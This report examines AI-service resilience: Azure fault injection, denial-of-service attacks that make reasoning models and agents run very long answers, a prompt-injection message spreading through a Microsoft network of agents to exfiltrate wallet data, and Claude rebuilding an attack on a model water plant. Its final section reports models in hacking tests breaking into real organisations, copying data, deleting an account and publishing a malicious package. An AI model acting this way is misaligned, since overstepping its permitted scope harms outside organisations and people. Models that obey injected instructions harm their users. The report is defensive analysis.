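Restricted permissions are another safeguard in Azure. Chaos Studio runs experiments through its own account, and Microsoft advises customers to give that account permissions only on the resources they mean to test. A mistake in an experiment's design then can't directly affect anything else, though services that depend on those resources may still fail. This limit matters more now that Microsoft lets AI agents set up and run these experiments "without a person in the loop".

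The engineers then start the fault, and Chaos Studio shuts down every machine in the chosen zone. A fuller version of the test also forces the database to switch to a standby copy in another zone. Microsoft added this fuller test in Workspaces, a version of Chaos Studio that was in public preview by July 2026 and includes ready-made scenarios based on real Azure incidents.

### Reading the result

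Microsoft separates the result into two layers. The platform layer covers whether the machines and the database came back within the recovery time objective and whether traffic reached them. The application layer covers whether the customer's code handled the disruption, for example by finishing interrupted transactions and keeping the data correct.

Microsoft's walkthroughs give no measured results, but a hypothetical example shows why the layers matter. Suppose the recovery time objective is ten minutes. The database switches over in two minutes and the replacement machines are running after six, so the platform has met the objective. But the application keeps trying to use its old database connections, and every request fails until an engineer restarts the application after 40 minutes. Anyone watching only the machines would have recorded a recovery in six minutes. Microsoft's real examples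 of hidden faults are just as mundane, and include a health check misconfigured years ago and a database address hard-coded to one region.

The status that Chaos Studio reports can also be misleading. In Microsoft's *Tutorial* on the database scenario, the run ends with the status "Succeeded", which means that Chaos Studio managed to cause the faults. The application might have been down throughout. When Microsoft announced Workspaces, it promised a report with a recovery timeline. According to its technical documentation, however, the report lists only which faults ran, when, and on what, and users should check recovery with their own monitoring. A separate preview feature, the zone-down drill, comes closer to showing whether an application recovered. It causes the fault, carries out the recovery plan and then returns everything to normal, and Microsoft says that it shows how long each component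 was down.

The same tutorial tells users to remove any read replicas (extra copies of a database that help answer queries) because the scenario fails with them in place. A customer who normally depends on replicas would have to test a slightly different system from the one in use.

Even a drill that runs perfectly only imitates the loss of a zone. Microsoft says that its scenarios simulate selected effects and are "not an actual Azure zone or service outage". For a cache, which stores frequently used data for quick access, Microsoft says that a zone-down drill restarts the main node. A restart is much gentler than a power cut. The drill also affects only one customer. If a zone were really lost, every customer there would look for replacement machines at once, and the automatic replacement that worked in the drill might fail because no machines were left.

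Workspaces can break the databases, networks and identity systems that an AI application depends on, but Microsoft says it does not yet cover changes in a model's behaviour under load.

### Combining the two

The two programmes measure different things even where the names sound alike.

| Part of resilience | Red and blue teams | Fault injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting | How long attackers need to reach a position from which they could disrupt the service | Whether spare capacity absorbs the chosen fault |
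| Containing | How far attackers spread through accounts and systems | How far the failure spreads, and how many requests fail |
| Detecting | Whether defenders notice people who are hiding | Whether monitoring notices a fault that isn't hidden |
| Recovering | Time to evict the attackers and undo their changes | Time until the service works for its users again |

The best reason to combine them is that ready-made scenarios mostly imitate accidents. In a zone scenario, the other zones stay up, which is reasonable for a fire or a power cut. But an attacker with a single stolen account, if it had the right permissions, could switch off all three zones, or disable the standby database and then the main one, so every copy could fail from the same cause.

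A red team could find such an account and stop there, as its rules require. Engineers could then reproduce the attacker's last step, such as shutting down every zone, as an injected fault in an isolated copy of the service and time the recovery. The results would also help the red team choose its next target, such as a component whose failure takes an hour to repair. Microsoft's "purple team" exercises, in which selected attackers and defenders work together and share information as they go, are already a suitable format for this. However, its published descriptions of those exercises concern security incidents and don't mention fault injection.

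Combining them has drawbacks. Defenders know about a purple-team exercise in advance, so it can't test whether they would have noticed the attack by themselves. A realistic copy of a large cloud service is expensive and hard to keep identical to the original, so it may lack flaws that exist in production, such as a health check that somebody misconfigured years ago. Nelson also points out that a red team finds problems late, when the risk is already live and repairs cost more. He would rather that engineers caught them in design reviews, and a programme of elaborate attacks followed by failures could take engineers away from those reviews.

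The hardest question is whether to break the live service. Microsoft advises customers to start in a test environment, and it lets its red team attack production only because the team doesn't cause outages, so neither practice actually disrupts the live service.

A rough calculation shows when a live test would be worthwhile. Suppose a hidden flaw would turn the loss of a zone into a four-hour outage. A live drill would expose the flaw but cause only ten minutes of downtime, because engineers are standing by to end it, and they would then fix the flaw. Ten minutes is one twenty-fourth of four hours, so on average the drill prevents more downtime than it causes within a year only if the chance of losing the zone that year is above about 4%. If there is no flaw, the drill causes almost no downtime. For rarer accidents, the drill takes more than a year to make up for the downtime it causes,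 and a test environment looks better.

The calculation is less helpful for attacks, because nobody can estimate that 4% from past failures when an attacker chooses the moment. It also assumes that the engineers can end the drill after ten minutes. If the fault spreads to systems they didn't expect it to reach, the drill itself causes the four-hour outage, and it affects customers who never agreed to take part.

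## Overloading AI models and networks of agents

Attackers commonly overload an online service by sending more requests than its servers can handle. This works against AI services too, but a few well-chosen requests can also overload them, because the computation a request requires depends heavily on its content. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. Two questions of the same length can therefore occupy the hardware for very different amounts of time. The difference can be even larger with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and can generate thousands of extra tokens for a hard question.

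If a normal answer takes 500 tokens and a crafted request draws 20,000, one crafted request uses the output capacity of forty normal ones. A service that can write 500,000 tokens a minute can answer 1,000 normal requests or 25 crafted ones in that minute. An attacker could use all of its capacity by sending one crafted request every two or three seconds, and anyone counting requests would see traffic rise by only 2.5%.

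More generally, if a fraction *h* of requests are hostile and each costs *k* times as much as a normal one, the hostile share of the work is:

*hk* / (*hk* + 1 − *h*)

If each hostile request takes 40 times as much work as an ordinary one (*k* = 40), hostile requests take up 29% of the work when they make up 1% of traffic, and 82% when they make up 10%.

Long requests also increase the number of requests in progress at once. On average, this number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request takes. If 20 requests arrive each minute and take six seconds each, two are in progress on average. If one in ten takes 100 seconds instead, the average rises to about five. Each request holds some of the server's memory until it finishes, and once the memory is full, new requests have to wait.

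### Denying a service and running up its bill

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists two techniques for overloading AI systems. "Denial of AI Service" covers both floods of requests and inputs that demand "heavy amounts of useless compute". "Cost Harvesting" is meant to increase the victim's bill. In March 2026 MITRE added three variants of Cost Harvesting: many ordinary requests, a few expensive ones, and instructions that trick an AI agent into needless work.

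Many cloud services add servers automatically when demand rises, so an overload attack may cost the owner money without slowing the service. If the owner can't or won't pay for more servers, the same attack makes users wait longer.

MITRE labels denial of service "Demonstrated" and cost harvesting only "Feasible". Neither is labelled "Realized", which marks techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. But MITRE's catalogue does include a 2024 case in which criminals ran up other people's AI bills by using stolen credentials to resell access to cloud-hosted models. Researchers at the security company Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. MITRE distinguishes this kind of hijacking from cost harvesting because the thieves want the computing power for themselves, though the victim is billed either way.

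The MathGPT application sent users' maths questions to GPT-3, an OpenAI model, which turned them into Python programs. The application then ran each program and displayed the result. In January 2023, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp found prompts that made GPT-3 write programs that did other things. He used them to hang the application and to obtain its secret key for GPT-3, which he could have used to exhaust its query budget.

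The heavy computation in this attack came after GPT-3 had finished writing the program. A cap on the length of GPT-3's answers wouldn't have helped, because an endless program can be two lines long. When Stumpp reported the problem, the teams behind MathGPT and its host, Streamlit, filtered certain prompts and replaced the key. The filter seems weak, because a user can word the same request in many ways. A time limit on the programs would stop an endless one regardless of the wording, but MITRE's account doesn't mention such a limit.

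### Inputs that prolong a model's answer

In 2020, researchers described "sponge examples", inputs that maximise a model's energy use or delay. Reasoning models have since given attackers much more scope to do this. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested short, natural-sounding prompts on ten models, including three commercial ones that newer versions have replaced. The table compares the average number of tokens the models generated in response to different inputs.

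| Model | Short factual question | Competition maths problem | Crafted prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

Liu and colleagues report that crafted prompts draw six to seven times as many tokens as benign ones, but the ratio depends on which benign questions are used for comparison. Crafted prompts drew about 5.5 times as many tokens as short factual questions from GPT-5 and 62 times as many from Claude 4.5, but on average only about 1.6 times as many as competition maths problems. An attacker could therefore do much of the same damage with past competition problems, which no filter could reasonably treat as hostile.

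The same team simulated a server that handled one request at a time, in order of arrival. When crafted prompts replaced 10% of the ordinary requests, they took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the server answered 4.3 ordinary requests a minute instead of 8.5. Even at 1% of requests, crafted prompts took up 20.7% of the time.

These results are most worrying for an organisation that runs a model on a few servers of its own. A large provider has far more machines, and an attacker would have to send an enormous number of requests to make up a tenth of its traffic. The threat also depends on what the attacker pays. An attacker who pays by the token is charged for all 20,000 tokens of a crafted answer. Liu and colleagues point out that a subscriber pays a largely fixed fee, so the provider bears the extra cost.

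In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) attacked three open models, whose files anyone can download. On school-level maths problems, the average answer from a small version of DeepSeek's R1 grew from 424 tokens to 13,346, a 31.5-fold increase, and the time it took rose from under five seconds to 105. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote about eight times as much as normal, and QwQ-32b about three times. This attack used the models' internal details, but a version that didn't need them still lengthened answers up to 18.5-fold.

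The researchers also ran the small R1 model as a service receiving a steady 20 requests a minute. When crafted queries made up 10% of the traffic, users waited two to three times as long for the first token of an answer. In extreme cases, the attacks exhausted the server's graphics processors and the service failed completely.

The long answers were also often wrong. On a harder set of maths problems, the small model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because it reached its output limit before giving a final answer. An attacker won't care about the answer, but the person sending the query isn't always the attacker. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) distinguishes a malicious user who slows the service for everyone else from an honest user whose system processes tampered data and runs up an unexpectedly large bill.

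In an attack of the latter kind, the attacker need not send the service any traffic. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes OverThink, an attack that plants decoy problems in public content that a model will read while answering someone else's question. The model used up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens and still gave the correct answer. The attack is harder to notice when the answer is correct, because the victim sees only a slower response or a higher bill.

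### Why agents cost more to attack and to defend

An AI agent works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious tool draws the agent into a long chain of calls. No single answer from the agent has to exceed the maximum length, and the agent still completes the task.

The computation an agent needs can grow much faster than the number of steps it takes, because it typically rereads everything so far at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 1,275,000 over fifty, about 23 times as many. Servers can reduce the computation by reusing some earlier results.

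In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) list three ways to exhaust an agent's resources: a growing history, tools that return huge outputs, and errors that make the agent keep retrying. Their defence limits the total number of tokens that the model reads and writes across all steps. In their experiments, it kept consumption within that limit while the agents could still do ordinary work. The defence depends on the attacker being unable to tamper with the system that runs the agent.

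### What Microsoft's AI Red Team reports

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. It drew on tests of the company's agents, reviews by other Microsoft teams and interviews with outside practitioners. Microsoft defines a security failure as a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, so overloading an agent would qualify. But the case study illustrating the taxonomy was about corrupting an agent's memory to steal data.

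The June 2026 update, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, draws on a year of exercises against agents already in use. It adds seven failure modes, including hijacked goals, compromised plug-ins and agents that believe other agents' false claims about their permissions. None of the seven is specifically about availability, and the findings Microsoft summarises from the exercises don't include a slowdown, an outage or a runaway bill.

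This is weak evidence that agents are hard to overload, because Microsoft doesn't say whether its AI Red Team tried to overload them. The red team that attacks Microsoft's live cloud isn't allowed to cause downtime, and a similar rule for the AI Red Team would explain the gap.

Some of the weaknesses the team found could still easily lead to overload. The team often managed to plant instructions in an agent's memory, and one success was enough to carry them into later sessions. If the instructions called for needless work, the agent might repeat it in every session. Microsoft's recommended defences include limiting how much outside content can influence a session, which might also reduce how much text the agent has to reread.

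### How one message spread through a network of agents

*Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), which Microsoft Research published two months before the update, includes a result about availability. It reports attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted on a forum, exchanged direct messages and traded goods. The agents ran on versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so they kept acting without anyone prompting them. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of shared history.

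In one test, the researchers sent one agent a single message asking it to send back private data from its owner's wallet, choose another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. It stopped only when the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take.

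The main aim was to steal data, but Microsoft Research also classifies the result as a denial of service. The message triggered more than 100 model calls, about 17 per agent, which the platform charged to the agents' owners. It also used up the agents' tool allowances, which may have kept them from doing other work.

The fault could spread without any server failing. Each agent did roughly what it was built to do, which was to read messages, follow reasonable-looking requests and contact other agents. Traffic stayed fairly steady because each agent forwarded the message to only one other. If each had forwarded it to two, ten rounds would have produced 2,046 messages in a large enough network.

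Another test came closer to that kind of growth. The researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another on the forum, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. Each comment made the post more visible, which attracted more comments. The accusing agent wrote 108 of the comments. The platform already enforced a 30-minute delay between posts, and if the same delay had applied to comments, those 108 would have taken more than two days.

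Tracing an attack through such a network is also difficult. In a third test, the researchers asked an agent to collect information, and it wrote its own, more detailed questions instead of forwarding the original message. The agent that answered them could not tell who had started the exchange.

The study also found some resistance. A few agents began to warn others about suspicious messages, and one wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Depending on this resistance would be risky, since the false accusation spread through the same forum.

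The researchers argue that tests of single agents miss these risks. Microsoft supports this by contrasting the network with an earlier simulated marketplace, where frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were "nearly immune" to planted instructions. The contrast is less convincing because GPT-4o, which was among the models that did badly in the marketplace, also ran some of the network's agents. Part of the network's weakness may therefore come from GPT-4o itself. The researchers don't report success rates by model or how many times they tried the circulating message. Their study shows that such a loop can happen, but measuring how much the network adds would require testing the same models alone and in a network.

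### What limits prevent, and whom they inconvenience

Capping the length of each answer is the most direct defence. For the example service that writes 500,000 tokens a minute, a cap of 4,000 tokens would raise the number of crafted requests needed to use all its capacity from 25 a minute to 125. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, lowering the cap from about 32,000 tokens to about 4,000 reduced the loss of ordinary throughput from 50% to 28.5%. The drawback is for people with hard questions. Answers to the competition problems averaged nearly 12,000 tokens, so a cap of 4,000 would cut many of them off.

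Miao and colleagues compared several defences by counting the requests in progress on their test server.

| Situation | Requests in progress |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary traffic | 2.2 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 |
| Attack, cap on output tokens | 6.2 |
| Attack, limit on each user's requests | 16.4 |
| Attack, blocking of internet addresses | 7.4 |
| Attack, blocking, but the attacker keeps changing address | 19.3 |

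Limiting each user's requests barely helped, because the attacker didn't need many. Blocking addresses worked until the attacker switched to new ones, and it can also lock out honest users who share an address, for example in an office. The cap worked best but still left almost three times the normal number of requests in progress.

Limiting each user's tokens would make more sense than limiting their requests. Someone who had just used 20,000 tokens would then have to wait, whether the tokens came from one request or forty. Honest heavy users would also have to wait, and an attacker could still spread the work over many accounts.

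Providers could instead try to recognise hostile requests, which would spare everyone else. So far this works badly. Liu and colleagues checked both the prompt and the beginning of the answer, but the two checks together caught only 1.6% of the crafted prompts. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) explains that filters for unnatural text catch gibberish but miss coherent prompts, and recommends monitoring behaviour instead. A second model can act as a guard, but an attacker can try to overload that too. *SHIELD* (2026) therefore gives its guard a small token budget and allows it to flag as suspicious any query that exhausts the budget, which could include legitimate but complicated queries.

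Time limits would stop endless programs like MathGPT's and agents stuck in a loop, but they would also stop legitimate jobs that are slow. An agent that meets a temporary fault may need to retry several times, which at first looks like a runaway loop. Chen and colleagues criticise existing defences for handling this trade-off poorly. Stopping an agent partway can also leave its work incomplete, for example with only half the files in a folder moved.

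A spending limit protects the owner's money but can let an attacker cause an outage. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a 20,000-token answer costs 20 cents, so 500 requests crafted to produce answers of that length would use up a daily budget of $100. If the application then shuts down until midnight, nobody can use it. Separate budgets for each user would limit the damage better, at least where the application can tell its users apart.

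For networks of agents, Microsoft Research suggests limiting how often agents can send messages and how many times a message can be forwarded, and quarantining messages that seem to be spreading. A limit of three forwards would have stopped the circulating message before it reached all six agents. But a counter attached to a message doesn't work if an agent rewrites the request as a new message, as one did in the study, so the platform would have to track which message led to which. A forwarding limit would also block some legitimate work, such as a request that has to pass through five departments.

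### A predictable name

None of these limits would have helped against a flaw in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and running models. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Environments Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2025), the service gave predictable names to container registries, which store the packaged software a project needs. An attacker could use this to deny service to a customer's workspace without logging in. The advisory, ZDI-25-422, doesn't explain how, but presumably the attacker could claim a name before the service did.

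The attack didn't involve a model. Nitesh Surana of the security company Trend Micro reported the flaw in July 2024, and the advisory came out in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The flaw's severity score was only 3.7 out of 10, because the attack was difficult and its effect on availability was low. Microsoft could correct the naming without shortening anyone's answers, but an AI provider can't block questions that take a lot of computation without turning away people who have a good reason to ask them.

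## Anthropic's simulated attacks on a water treatment plant

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, used Anthropic's Claude to run cyberattacks on a model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, the goal was to speed up adversary emulation, which means reproducing a particular attack to find out where a system is vulnerable and what its defenders fail to notice. The defenders can then make changes and test them by running the same attack again. Rebuilding the attack is the slow part. Loc Truong, the data scientist who led the project, explains in PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) that defenders usually receive only a written description, which somebody has to turn back into a working attack.

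### The model plant

Much of the target was probably real equipment, although Anthropic calls it a "high-fidelity simulation". PNNL runs scale models of infrastructure, including a dam, a seaport and a freight railway, for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The target was presumably the model that PNNL calls its water treatment system platform. The platform has working pumps, valves, tanks and sensors, along with programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate such equipment. Its water comes from a reservoir, and a tank represents a water tower.

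PNNL says the model plant can reproduce overflowing tanks, badly mixed or filtered water, and operators losing track of what the plant is doing. It uses air in place of ozone and LEDs in place of the ultraviolet light that disinfects the water, so an attack on disinfection might only turn off some LEDs. The researchers would then have to calculate whether the water from a real plant would have made anyone ill.

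### How Claude rebuilt an attack

The researchers built an agent called ALOHA around Claude, using the Sonnet 4 model for this exercise. A person types in a description of an attack and tells ALOHA to recreate it. Claude turns the description into actions on the network, partly with tools that the researchers wrote in advance. ALOHA works with Caldera, MITRE's free software for simulating attacks. On its own, Caldera automates some of the work, but people still have to enter many settings by hand and fix new errors each time they run the attack, whereas ALOHA generates its own fixes.

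ALOHA then launches the attack against the target in an isolated, offline environment. The defenders strengthen the target, and ALOHA attacks again. Working offline is a sensible precaution because other tests of Claude's hacking ability have reached real organisations by mistake.

The attack on the water plant had more than 100 steps, but the published accounts describe only one part in detail, where an ordinary user gains wider privileges. Windows has a security feature called User Account Control that restricts what programs can do without approval. The researchers had given Claude a tool for bypassing it, but the tool was unreliable. In SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Truong describes a failure in which a broken network connection stopped the agent from downloading a file it needed. Claude switched to another known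 technique and reached the same objective.

This flexibility saves the researchers work, but it can make results harder to interpret. Suppose the defenders block the technique the original attackers used, and ALOHA gets in with another one. The repair stopped the original attack, but the plant is still vulnerable to a slight variation on it. The defenders need to know both facts, and they couldn't learn either from a log that records only "attack succeeded".

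Mistakes in the original attack cause a similar problem. Kristopher Willis, who worked on ALOHA with Truong, told SIGNAL Media about a leaked playbook for Conti, a type of ransomware. It contained some wrong commands, which Willis said could help defenders recognise that adversary. If an agent silently corrected them, its attack would be harder to recognise than the real one.

### Three hours instead of weeks

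PNNL estimates that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. Accounts differ on what the three hours covered. Anthropic says ALOHA reconstructed the attack in that time, SIGNAL Media says ALOHA completed the attack sequences, and PNNL's news release says that defending against the attack took three hours. Anthropic's version seems the most likely, because the news release then compares the three hours with the weeks it usually takes to reconstruct such an attack. Working out how to stop the attack and installing the protection could take much longer.

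Truong says that a small action might take ALOHA a millisecond and a person several minutes. At five minutes each, 100 steps would take a person a little over eight hours, so most of the several weeks must go to other work, such as searching through hundreds of tools, adapting the attack to the target and repairing whatever breaks. That other work is also why rebuilding an attack can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

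Three hours is about 27 times as fast as two 40-hour weeks. But PNNL's figure for the usual time is an estimate, and none of the accounts makes clear whether the three hours include writing the tools. If the tools took 80 hours to write, the first attack would have taken 83 hours, about as long as doing it by hand. If the researchers could reuse the tools, the average over ten attacks would fall to 11 hours. A fair comparison would give the same attack to experts with and without ALOHA, count preparation time, and check that both groups reproduced what the real attackers did.

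Even so, the exercise is reasonable evidence that AI can speed up building a test. Willis also says that working through the Conti playbook by hand took 20 to 30 days a few years ago, and that ALOHA does it in about an hour. At that speed, defenders could repeat an attack after every change to their system. Sonnet 4 was no longer one of Anthropic's leading models by the time the company described the exercise, so newer models would presumably do better.

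The exercise is much weaker evidence that an attacker could disrupt the model plant. None of the accounts mentions an overflow, badly treated water or a confused operator, and none gives the number of attempts or the share that succeeded. ALOHA could have completed all 100 steps on the plant's computers while the water flowed normally. To show a disruption, PNNL would need to publish measurements of the water, such as tank levels before, during and after the attack. It would also need to say whether anyone was trying to stop the attack.

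### Why a water plant is different from a website

A water plant usually takes longer to disrupt and to restore than a website does. An attacker who controls a website's servers can take it offline in seconds, and its engineers can sometimes restore it within minutes.

For example, suppose a tank holds 1,000 cubic metres of water, 250 cubic metres flow through it each hour, and the plant keeps the chlorine at 1 milligram per litre. An attacker switches off the pump that adds the chlorine. If the water in the tank is well mixed, the concentration *c* after *t* hours is:

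*c*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/4)

The 4 is the number of hours the flow takes to replace one tankful. Suppose the attacker also freezes the sensor's reading and the plant's minimum safe level is 0.2 milligrams per litre.

| Hours after the pump stops | Chlorine in the tank (mg per litre) | Reading on the operator's screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 6.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
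| 8 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

An operator who relied on the screen alone wouldn't notice the attack. One who tested a sample by hand every four hours would discover it while the water was still safe. With a test every eight hours, unsafe water could leave the tank for more than an hour and a half before anyone noticed.

Recovery is slow for the same reason. If the operator restarts the pump when the concentration has fallen to 0.2, the concentration takes another 8.3 hours to get back to 0.9. The plant's computers could meet a recovery time objective of ten minutes while the water was still hours from normal. Staff might also have to flush out water that had already reached the pipes.

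False sensor readings can lead operators to do the damage themselves. If the screen shows a nearly empty tank, they may keep filling it until it overflows.

Safety interlocks can prevent some of this. An interlock blocks a dangerous action whatever the operator or the control program commands. For example, a float switch can cut the power to a pump when the tank is nearly full. This works well if the switch has its own circuit. If the interlock is instead code in a controller that the attacker has taken over, the attacker can disable it along with the normal controls, which is a common-cause failure. Interlocks also tend to make a plant safe by stopping something, so an attacker who wants to cut off the water might trip them on purpose.

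Manual operation is another protection, which most websites lack. If staff can open valves and run pumps by hand, a plant can keep supplying water with its control computers switched off. But that takes enough people who know how to do it, and Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that many operators of critical services face staffing and budget constraints.

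Sabin also points out that unexpected traffic or commands can upset industrial systems, so even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt them. The share of attacks that fail is a reasonable measure of a website's resistance, but it could make a water plant look safer than it is.

### Newer tests on industrial systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds test ranges, simulated networks that AI models can attack without harming real systems. Its Cooling Tower range focuses on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in spring 2026. But according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

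AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in six of ten. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

PNNL gave Claude a description of the attack to follow and reported how much time Claude saved, so its result is the better evidence of how much work AI could save a defender. AISI measured how often a model could plan and carry out a long attack by itself, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. That is better evidence of what an unskilled attacker could do with AI.

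AISI's task was easier than a real attack because the models started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and were not penalized for setting off alarms. Alarms matter in a long attack because small risks of detection add up. If each of 100 steps independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, an attacker would get through all of them unnoticed 37% of the time. At 3% per step, that would fall to 5%.

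A fast attacker may not need to stay unnoticed. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested AI models in an isolated industrial laboratory, where the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that they got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Defenders who need an hour to respond would be too late to keep such an attacker away from the controls, but in the chlorine example they would still have more than five hours before the water became unsafe. Other equipment allows less time, since a valve that closes too quickly can burst a pipe.

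The models in Booz Allen's laboratory also moved physical equipment, which is closer to disrupting a plant than anything in the accounts of PNNL's exercise. But moving equipment doesn't necessarily disrupt the service, because a plant can often keep working with one valve in the wrong position.

The security company Frenos tested only planning. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Sabin reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, but three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. With differences that large, the choice of model can determine the result of a test. Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody else can check the figures for a particular one. The setup was also fairly simple, and one of Frenos's founders thought better tools could have improved the models' performance.

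Better network security may not stop the strongest models either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the public versions might refuse to help. But the results suggest the IT barriers that stopped the early version of Mythos Preview will not stop newer models for long.

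### What it would take to show that a real plant is vulnerable

None of these tests shows that an attacker could disrupt a particular real plant. That depends on details that vary between plants, such as whether the interlocks have their own circuits, whether the office network connects to the controllers, and how often someone tests the water by hand.

The early stages of an attack probably carry over best from a model plant to a real one. Tina Ellis, a PNNL security analyst who took part in two training exercises on water treatment plants, told PNNL (2024) that attackers would probably get into the laboratory's network in similar ways, even though its infrastructure is different. The final stages depend much more on the particular plant's pumps, interlocks and staff.

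With the owner's permission, a red team could test the route to the controls at a real plant and then stop, as Microsoft's red team does before causing downtime. Engineers could reproduce the remaining steps on a model with the same controllers and interlocks, and the plant's staff could practise running it by hand. Together, these tests would provide much stronger evidence than an attack on a generic model, although they would still miss differences between the model and the plant.

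Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes real attacks on Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an unidentified intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. At a municipal water and drainage utility, the intruder used AI to identify and target the industrial control environment. The case shows that attackers already use AI to look for such systems, but targeting a control system falls far short of interrupting the water supply.

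### Anthropic's own service

Anthropic's account of the water plant doesn't describe an attempt to disrupt Claude's own service, and neither do its postmortem of the three bugs in 2025, its 2026 update on Claude Code, or its report on the tests that reached real organisations. Anthropic may well run such tests privately. It would have good reason not to publish the results, since they could show attackers weaknesses to exploit.

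The 2025 routing bug is a partial substitute for a test, because the fault occurred in the live service and the people who had to find it had no warning. It provides evidence about detection, which took most of a month, and about how far one kind of error spread, but not about what would happen if Claude lost one of the cloud platforms it runs on, or if an attacker sent it thousands of requests crafted to produce very long answers. Outsiders could judge a test of either only if Anthropic said what it attacked and how hard, what share of users lost the service or got worse answers, and how long recovery took.

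## When AI developers' tests reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Neither company meant to disrupt anyone's service. The tests measured hacking ability, so both companies had removed or weakened the safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. Testing without full safeguards is safe only if the attack can't leave the test range, as in PNNL's offline attacks on a model water plant.

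### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on 30 July and a fourth in September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information, the "flag", on another machine. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

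| Model | Why it looked elsewhere | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Took control of an organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | It hadn't found the flag after about 1,800 actions | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
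| Mythos 5 | It hoped to reach its target through PyPI, a public software library | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The test environment had shut down its target after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's system | It recognised that the company was real |

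Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even someone checking the network logs every few hours could have stopped it early.

Claude reached the organizations through an open connection and didn't have to break out of anything, although ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes the models as having escaped. Claude used only basic hacking methods, so a much less capable model might have done similar damage through the same connection.

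### Searching the records

Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Claude had attacked real organisations in six of them, or about one in 23,500.

Spot checks usually miss anything that rare. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have needed to review about 55,000. Before the incidents, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

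To save time, Anthropic used AI agents in its first review, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company found them in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The discovery is a good argument for outside investigations, since preparing for one exposed the gap before METR had begun.

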